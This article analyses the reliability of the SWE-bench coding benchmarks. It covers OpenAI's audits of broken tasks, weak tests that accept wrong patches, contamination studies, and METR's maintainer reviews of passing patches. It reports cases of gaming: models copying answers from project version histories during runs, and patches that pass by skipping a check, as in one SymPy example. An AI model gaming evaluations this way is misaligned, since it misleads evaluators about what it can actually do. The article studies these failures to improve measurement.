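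Scores are lower on the commercial set than on the public one. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and 47.1%. Private code may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the public projects in training.

### The July audit of SWE-bench Pro

The rapid rise led OpenAI to examine Pro as it had examined Verified. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it describes a search that started with an automatic filter. The filter went through the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these 286 tasks reviewed in two ways:

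- *Agent-assisted review.* Agents built on OpenAI's Codex ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied how models had failed. After several such passes, a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
- *Review by engineers.* Five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinion from the description, tests and reference patch before they saw the automatic analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

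OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Overly strict tests and unstated requirements were again among the main faults, despite Scale AI's added instructions. The audit also found misleading descriptions, which lead the agent toward behavior that fails the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library. The description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

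The remaining category is *low-coverage tests*, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch can pass. The two reviews differed most on this category. Engineers chose it more often than any other label on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the share at 4.1%. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

The 30% is easier to interpret than the 59.4% from February, because the filter covered the whole public set. But nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the audit would have missed any faults in them. The engineers also knew the tasks they reviewed had been flagged. OpenAI reports no comparison with unflagged tasks, so readers can't tell how often the engineers would call an ordinary task broken.

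OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to 8 July 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, an audit from outside OpenAI had already found serious faults in February. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks and concluded that Pro was much worse than Verified. The most common fault was lenient tests, which in many cases barely checked the required function. A random sample is better suited to finding this fault than a search guided by failed attempts, because weak tests let models pass. OpenAI may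 therefore have underestimated how common weak tests are in Pro.

### Withdrawal and replies

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement. It argued that issues and pull requests make poor test questions because people write them to collaborate with each other, often over a long discussion. It asked experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models had copied answers from the projects' version histories.

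Scale AI removed some tests from *SWE-Bench Pro* on 9 February, before either audit appeared, according to the notes to its code. Some were outdated, such as ones that required the year to be 2025, and others it had never meant to include. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI's second audit, Scale Labs still listed unreliable testing among the problems that Pro was designed to solve, and its page did not mention OpenAI's findings. The SWE-bench developers have responded to the criticism of Verified with the gradual repairs that Epoch AI mentions.

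### Tests that accept wrong patches

A task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, shows how a faulty patch can pass a weak test. The issue concerns `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to data points and should handle missing *x* and *y* values. The hidden test uses only data in which both columns have missing values. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes the missing values from each column separately and reports an error if the columns then differ in length. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only the *x* column has a missing value.

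In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this case by having GPT-4o write additional tests. They ran the new tests on the reference patches and on patches that agents had submitted to the public leaderboard. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had passed those tasks with 584 patches, and the new tests showed that 92 of these were wrong.

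The grading program, which reads a log to determine which tests passed, also sometimes misread test entries that ran over two lines. After Yu and colleagues corrected this and similar errors, another check showed that 79 patches had wrongly passed. Together, the new tests and the corrected program overturned 169 passes.

These corrections changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had been first with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Both fell to 53.6%, leaving them tied. Yu and colleagues could check only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and GPT-4o will have missed some useful tests, so probably more than 26 tasks have weak tests.

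Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found a larger effect in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a study of 877 passing patches from three agents. They noticed that Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something that the reference patch did not. This lowered the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

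Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests designed to give different results for an agent's patch and the reference patch. The tests did so for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. A difference does not prove that the agent's patch is wrong, since an issue may allow more than one behavior. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51.

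One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy. When automatic simplification was off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points that really had imaginary coordinates. None of the hidden tests used such a point.

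From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which would have raised the agents' scores by a little over six points. The estimate assumes that the 77 patches are typical of all 260, but it is cautious in counting none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong.

Adding tests can solve this problem but can also cause valid patches to be rejected. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for all 500 Verified tasks. Its developers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks because these tests depended on details of the reference patch. The revised tests then rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Some of the rejected patches may be valid alternatives, since an extra test can only make a benchmark stricter and may itself be wrong.

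Better tests would still miss some of what matters to a project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches in the study.

### Why the errors need not cancel

The faults push scores in opposite directions:

| Fault | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | A correct patch fails | Lowers it |
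| Unstated requirement | A patch that does all the issue asks fails | Lowers it |
| Misleading description | A patch that follows the description fails | Lowers it |
| Weak test | A wrong or incomplete patch passes | Raises it |

It might seem that these errors would roughly balance, but strict tests affect only correct patches, while weak tests matter only when a patch is wrong. The balance therefore depends on how good the agent is. Let *q* be the share of tasks for which an agent writes a correct patch, *r* the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and *w* the share of wrong patches that they accept. The score is then

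*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*w*

The errors cancel only if *qr* = (1 − *q*)*w*. Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones:

| Tasks with a correct patch | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 6 points too high |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points too low |

The same tests give the weak agent too high a score and the strong one too low a score, so a true gap of 70 points appears as 56. Even at 50%, where the total is right, some individual results are wrong, and they would mislead a company that used them to find out which kinds of bug its agent can fix. Rankings can also change, because two agents with equal scores may have benefited from different numbers of weak tests.

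Real error rates also vary between models. If all 82 faulty tasks in Verified were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, although the benchmark's developers may have repaired some of them by then. On Pro, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.0%, failing about 51 tasks, so it must have passed nearly 200 of the 249 that engineers had called broken, assuming Anthropic used the same 731 tasks.

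At these levels, strict tests can no longer lower the best scores by much. Opus 5 lost only three points on Verified, so strict tests can have lowered its score by no more than that. Weak tests could have raised its score by more than three points, because a wrong patch that passes counts as a success. Published studies of weak tests mostly cover older agents, so it is unclear how much weak tests raise the scores of current models.

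A model can sometimes pass an overly strict test by following the project's conventions, for example by naming a function that reads annotations `get_annotation`. It may also have memorized the name from the reference patch, and OpenAI found evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training. An overly strict test gives a model that has memorized the name an advantage over equally skilled models that haven't.

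## Have the models seen the answers? Tests for contamination in SWE-bench

To score 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a model must pass at least 57 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI found serious faults. To score 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, it must pass at least 105 of the 249 tasks that engineers called broken.

Weak tests explain some of the passes on Pro. OpenAI reports that for about 69 tasks, engineers chose weak tests as the label more often than any other. Even if a model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. The smaller counts from the agent-assisted review lower this minimum to 26.

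A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. That would put the highest possible score between 76% and 85%, but Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 93.0%.

Models may have passed these tasks from memory, or by guessing required names from a project's conventions. Some tests may be weaker than the reviewers realised. The reviewers may also have mistaken some hard tasks for impossible ones, especially since OpenAI chose which Verified tasks to review based on the failures of o3, a much weaker model than today's best. Arithmetic alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have looked for memorised answers directly.

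### Three routes to an answer

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, and found all 12 of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the reference patches. A model can learn a fix without seeing the pull request, because any copy of the project made after the fix contains the repaired lines.

*Later documentation is in the training data.* Release notes and manuals describe what changed in each version of a program. In one Django task, the hidden tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly specify. This was one of 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. While working on it, the model wrote that the option was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI confirms that Django 4.1 added it and attributes the model's knowledge to the release notes. A programmer who had used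 Django 4.1 would have had the same advantage.

An agent can look up the fix during a run if the project's version history continues past the date of the issue. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites a report on SWE-bench's project page that models could find reference patches this way.

To close this last route, Song removed later branches, version labels, and the log that Git, the version-control program, keeps of earlier states. Testers can also detect this kind of copying afterwards, because the record of the run includes the agent's commands. Recall from training leaves no such record, so researchers have to infer it from what a model writes.

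### What models can recall

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each SWE-bench Verified task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, reference patch and tests, and could change its approach after each answer. A second model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI then reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

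All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's number, Gemini recited the fix for the Django bug that let usernames end in a line break. Claude quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the four lines of code that the fix had removed. The probe shows that models from three companies had been trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks produced such results. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete patch.

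Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, made recall easier to count. They gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. They repeated the test on tasks that the models were less likely to have seen:

| Source of the tasks | Number of tasks | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 73% |
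| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 71% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 56% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 56% |

The pattern held when Liang and colleagues left out the issues that mention the file. In the tasks that remained, o3 still named the right file in 70% of those from Verified and 47% of those from other projects.

We would expect this pattern if models had memorised the benchmark, but the sets may also differ in difficulty. OpenAI chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess. Liang and colleagues compared project size and issue length for some of their sets, but not for the newer issues or the seven other projects. Even a model that has memorised the location of Django's login code may not be able to fix a particular bug in it.

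Their other tests concern the fixes themselves. In one, the models saw only the code just before each change and had to continue it. The share of Verified tasks in which a model exactly reproduced at least one changed passage ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. Some of these matches may be coincidence, since nearly a third of the reference patches in Verified change only one or two lines, and a good programmer might write the same lines.

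Another test, by Liang and colleagues, had a control group. They deleted the functions that needed changing, had models write them again, and measured the share of five-token sequences that also appeared in the reference version (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol). For Claude Opus 4, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. This is better evidence of memorization, because general familiarity with the projects should have helped almost as much on the newer issues.

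*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recall. Human experts divided each Verified issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one round at a time, starting with the vaguest. After each round, the experts judged whether the model had mentioned any task-specific detail that they had not yet revealed. Every model gave clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

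The 65% includes tasks on which a model produced only the name of a file or function, which might come from general knowledge of the project. The 18% is therefore a better measure of memorised answers. Chen and colleagues do not report repeating the exercise on newer tasks. Doing so would have shown how often the experts mistook a good guess for a memorised answer.

### Scores on disguised projects

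Chen and colleagues also tested whether familiarity with the projects affects the score. They disguised the Verified tasks by rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, changing the order of functions within files, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program converted the agent's commands back to the real names, so the same hidden tests could grade the result.

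| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 points |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most two points.

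Renaming can lower a model's score even if the model had not relied on memory, because it removes the information in good names. A newcomer can guess what a `QuerySet` does but would learn little from the name `LedgerSuite`. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that disguising file paths cut a small open model's success at finding the right file from 62.3% to 42.0%, but this drop may also reflect the loss of useful information in the paths.

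Chen and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise does not make tasks harder for a model that has never seen them. But the test was small. If the disguise had reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved by about a quarter, as it did on Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 instead of 19, and luck could easily hide a difference of that size.

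The disguise also made the agents take more actions. DeepSeek V4 Flash took about 100 per task instead of 46, and more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. Agents often explore very little on the original projects. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it solved. Familiarity with a project seems to help agents mainly by shortening the search.

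### Scores without the exposed tasks

Wu, He and colleagues tried to remove the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen in training. Their BenchChecker method needs only a model's written answers and the public history of each project, so it works on models whose training data is secret.

It first tests whether a model trained on a project at all. The researchers pick pieces of code that recur in the project but contain a word that is rare elsewhere, and check whether the model can supply that word. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability *P*₀, the chance of at least *k* successes in *n* attempts is

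*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀ⁱ (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* attempts from *n*. With *P*₀ = 0.1 and 20 attempts, six or more successes would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. BenchChecker then looks for the reference patch in the version of the project that existed at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If the patch is still there, the researchers count the task as contaminated.

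On three open models with known training data, the method caught about 98% of the contaminated Verified tasks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones. Wu, He and colleagues then applied it to submissions on two public leaderboards. These are the largest falls among the top ten submissions on each:

| Benchmark and model | All tasks | Clean tasks | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | 108 of 174 (62.1%) | 11.8% |
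| Multi-SWE-bench (Java), Llama 4 | 20 of 128 (15.6%) | 4 of 58 (6.9%) | 55.9% |

The percentages in the last column are relative, so the 11.8% is a fall of 8.3 percentage points. The 55.9% is based on four successes, and two more would have reduced it to 34%.

Some of the fall on Verified occurs because the clean tasks are harder. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 14% of the clean set but 8% of the benchmark. If the clean set had the benchmark's mix of difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4 would score about 65% on it, so more than a third of the 8.3-point fall is due to difficulty rather than contamination.

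Some tasks counted as clean may also have been contaminated. BenchChecker found every project in the training data of every closed model it examined, so a task's label depended entirely on whether its patch was still in the project at the cutoff. If programmers had removed or rewritten the fix by then, the task counted as clean, even though the model may have seen the fix in an older copy of the project. The method also misses answers in online discussions. If some "clean" tasks were contaminated, the true effect of exposure is larger than the measured one.

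Scores fell less for newer models. The best submission using GPT-4, from 2023, dropped from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative fall of 42.5%. The best one using Doubao-Seed, from 2025, dropped from 78.8% to 74.7%, a relative fall of 5.2%. Wu, He and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better, and that the benchmark reflected real progress despite the contamination.

### Does recall raise the score?

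A model that can recite a fix may also be able to work it out. Let *r* be the share of tasks whose fixes a model can recall, and *s* the share of those tasks that it would solve without the memory. If recall always led to success, it would add

*r*(1 − *s*)

to the score. Chen and colleagues' figure for recall of patches or tests was just over 18%. With *r* = 18% and *s* = 80%, memory would add 3.6 points. With *s* = 40%, it would add 10.8 points. Fixes of one or two lines are probably both the easiest to remember and the easiest to work out, which would make the gain smaller. On a task that demands an unstated function name, *s* is close to zero, so almost every useful memory would add a success. Memory therefore probably matters most on the faulty tasks. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen, for this reason, but gives no figures.

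Recall doesn't always lead to success, either. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact reference patch for a Django login bug, in which Django searched its database even when there was no username. GPT-5.2 did recall the new check for a missing username or password, but it put the check before the step in which Django looks for the username under another field name. The reference patch puts the check after that step. GPT-5.2's version could lock out everyone on a site where people log in with an email address. A model working as an agent can run the tests and correct such a mistake, but then it is no longer relying on memory alone.

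Wu, He and colleagues found 30 tasks with exposed patches that all of the top ten submissions on Verified failed. On 16 of these tasks, the agents edited the wrong place. The same ten submissions all solved 61 tasks that BenchChecker had classed as clean.

Song ran a small experiment to look for recall while a model was solving tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions, given only the issue text. Song expected memorised answers to be the same every time and reasoned ones to vary. For two Django tasks, the username and login tasks from OpenAI's probe, the model wrote identical patches in all five sessions, in under six seconds and without any analysis. Both patches were very close or identical to the reference, and both passed the tests.

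On the Astropy task from that probe, however, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem and wrote varied patches, even though Opus 4.5 had been able to quote the removed code. Song counts the earlier evidence on this task as a false alarm. Nine tasks are too few to estimate how often models recall a fix instead of reasoning. A model might also write the same simple two-line fix every time without having memorised it.

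These studies make it very likely that models have seen many of the answers, but the measured effect on scores is much smaller than the recall rates. The studies cover only models that scored about 81% or less on Verified, so it is less clear how much memorization contributes to scores above 95%. Models can reach those scores only by passing many of the faulty tasks.

### Why lower scores on newer benchmarks do not isolate memory

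A model may score lower on a newer benchmark partly because the tasks are harder, so it can be misleading to treat that score as the one without contamination, as companies and commentators sometimes do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on the 110 new tasks with the same harness, a gap of almost 30 points. Disguising the Verified projects reduced the gap by only 11 points. The disguise may not have removed all the effects of memorization, but much of the remaining gap probably comes from the new tasks being harder.

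SWE-bench Pro differs from Verified in even more ways, including patch size, programming languages and run limits. Comparing Pro's public and commercial sets avoids most of these differences. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about five points lower on the commercial set, but that could be because the private code is harder rather than because the model had memorized public answers.

A better test would compare at least two models with different training cutoffs. The tasks would come from the same projects, be chosen by the same rules, and date from before and after each cutoff. If memory raises scores, each model's scores should fall on tasks created after its own cutoff. If the newer tasks are harder, all the models' scores should fall from the same date.

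### Screens, new tasks and private tasks

AI companies can check their own results for signs of memorization. Anthropic reports in a footnote to its announcement *Claude Opus 4.7* that its screens flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds when those problems are excluded. A blogger objected in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic still advertised a Pro score of 64.3%, which includes the flagged problems, and did not identify them. Without the filtered score, outsiders can't use the screen to compare Opus 4.7 with another company's model.

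Anthropic gave more detail in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary of the card, a Claude model compared each patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability of memorisation from 0 to 1, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate check looked for copied comments. If one model's patch looked memorised, Anthropic removed the task from every model's score. A threshold of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of the tasks and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The two models had scored 93.9% and 80.8% on Verified, so a lead of at least 9.6 points remained.

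This is good evidence that copied patches do not explain most of the improvement between the two models. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, since both models may have benefited from memorizing the same fixes. A screen for similar text would also miss cases where a model reproduced the idea of a memorized fix in different code, or had learned only one required name from the release notes. And it may flag independent solutions to bugs that have only one sensible fix.

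With newly collected tasks, testers don't have to judge individual patches. SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench keep adding recent issues, so testers can choose ones that appeared after a model's release. The model can't have trained on those fixes, although it may still know the projects well. Each new batch is small, which makes scores less precise. A score of 17% has a standard error of 3.6 points on 110 tasks, compared with 1.7 points on 500. Chen and colleagues also say that such collections cover a limited range of issues. The tasks go out of date as soon as companies train newer models, and replacing them makes it hard to compare scores from different months.

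Engineers can also write new tasks for existing public projects. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents 284 such tasks, which involve answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising programs. The researchers screened the test-writing and reorganising tasks and found no clear evidence of leaked solutions. But once such tasks are published, their answers can enter later training data. OpenAI advises benchmark authors to protect their files with passwords or to include *canary strings*, unusual sequences of characters that help companies filter the files out of training data. Neither measure would help with SWE-bench, because its answers are part of the public projects.

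Keeping tasks private is the strongest protection against models training on them, provided that the companies whose models are tested don't keep and reuse the questions. OpenAI now favors privately written tasks, although it acknowledges that they take a lot of work to produce. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. OpenAI and independent auditors found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they could inspect its 731 public tasks, but they can't check the benchmark's private sets in the same way.

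## Maintainers review AI patches that passed the tests

Fresh or private tasks can keep a model from having seen the answers, but its patch still counts as a success if it passes the tests, without a maintainer reviewing it. METR therefore asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written patches for the benchmark's tasks. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

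### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The models' test scores on the 95 tasks were close to their scores on all 500, so the sample does not seem unusually easy or hard.

The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR deleted leftover debugging files because nobody had told the agents to remove them. It then put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, so the maintainers could review the patch on GitHub as they normally would.

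The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, mixed with 47 of the original human fixes. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but didn't say which ones or mention that the projects had already merged the human fixes. Since the reviewers could not run the projects' automated checks, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which would normally count against a pull request. This helped the agents, whose instructions had not asked for proper tests.

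The reviewer of each patch either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. Reviewers saw patches from several models for the same issue, but METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient over time.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which is questionable because OpenAI found overly strict tests in Verified. To check, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be several times higher, so the real gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate may be somewhat smaller than METR reported.

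### How the correction works

On average, the share of tasks with an accepted patch was 34.9 percentage points lower than the test score. However, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which pass the tests, so some rejections must reflect disagreements between maintainers or standards that have changed since the original merge.

METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets a corrected rate of 50%, and one whose patches they accept as often as the human fixes gets 100%. METR leaves the test scores unchanged because every human fix passes the tests. The correction reduces the average gap between test scores and acceptance rates from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points.

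These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If *s* is the average test score and *m* the average acceptance rate, then

*s* − *m* = 34.9 and *s* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *m*/0.68 − *m* = 10.7, so *m* is about 22.7 and *s* about 57.6:

| Average for the five models | Share of all tasks | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.6% | 100% |
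| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% | 39% |
| Accepted, after correction | 33.4% | 58% |

The maintainers therefore rejected about 61% of the passing patches. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the rejected share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the uncorrected figures. After correction, the share is about 42%, a little below METR's "roughly half".

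The correction assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones and never accept bad ones. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes, because these were already part of their projects. That would make the 68% too high and the corrected AI results too low.

The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR's error ranges don't include this uncertainty. The baseline's standard error is about 7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 82%. The corrected gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and 30 points with a baseline of 82%, so random error in the baseline is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

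METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this more lenient standard, so reviewers' differences of taste mattered less. The models' corrected results were still only about half their test scores. The reviewers applied the same opinions to human code and accepted it more often, which partly answers Simon Ritter, a software executive quoted by LeadDev as saying that whether code style is good or bad depends on the maintainer's opinion.

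### Why maintainers rejected working patches

Reviewers could choose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- *Code quality*: the code is wordy, badly styled or out of line with the project's standards.
- *Damage to other code*: the patch breaks something unrelated to the issue.
- *Failure of the core function*: the patch does not properly resolve the issue.

METR charts the shares for each model but gives no percentages in the text. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. Ritter noted that patches were rarely rejected for damaging other code.

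Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. The acceptance rate hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

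Weak tests probably account for only part of the gap. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, far below the 42% that METR's figures imply. The comparison is rough because the agents and projects differ, but it suggests that many of the rejected patches did what the issue asked and had other faults.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives percentages for a smaller, earlier study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of these had passed the tests, and most had several faults:

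| Fault | Share of the four passing patches |
|---|---|
| Too few tests | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 75% |
| Formatting or similar problems | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% |
| Failure of the core function | 25% |

Four patches are far too few for reliable percentages. These tasks were also much larger than those in the 2026 study, where human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with over 500 here.

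One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji or other characters that the computer stores in several parts. The agent's version counts the characters by adding one to the number of breaks between them. It then checks whether the count is zero, which it can never be. This check doesn't affect the output, so tests of the output can't detect it. A maintainer might still ask the agent to remove it, because later programmers would have to work out why it is there.

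### Limits of a single review

The agents had one attempt and could not respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. It expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards.

A rejected patch can also save a programmer time. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers had taken per task. Experiments that time developers with and without AI measure this benefit more directly. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR's (2026) update on a later experiment suggests that returning participants took 18% less time with newer tools,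 with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR warns that the true gain may be larger because the experiment missed some developers and tasks.

Only four maintainers reviewed the patches, so a project's standards are also hard to separate from one reviewer's. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so its larger gap could come from pytest's standards, that maintainer's strictness or the particular tasks.

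### Did accepted work improve more slowly than scores?

METR also fitted straight lines to the results by model release date. The corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. Without the correction, the difference was 15.5 points a year. By the same arithmetic as before, the test score rose by about 28 points a year and the corrected acceptance rate by about 18, so METR's trend lines show maintainers accepting patches from newer models at a higher rate.

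METR considers the difference in speed weak evidence. The difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the lines include only models that led the field when they came out. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

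| Model, in order of release | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are rough because Verified's estimated repair times are only broad ranges. METR is confident that horizons are much longer when measured by tests than by maintainers' reviews, but it is not confident about how fast either horizon is growing.

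*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, uses the same data to argue that AI models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three ways of describing the acceptance rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line. The blogger left out one of the five models at a time, fitted each description to the other four, and predicted the missing result. The flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

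The data cannot support such a strong conclusion. The typical error, found by taking square roots, was about 11 percentage points for the rising line and 10 for the flat one, a small difference with only five models. A flat line also has an advantage in such a small sample, because an unusual result can tilt a sloping line and make its predictions worse. The flat line even did better than the step the blogger saw in the data, so the method may not detect real improvements of this size.

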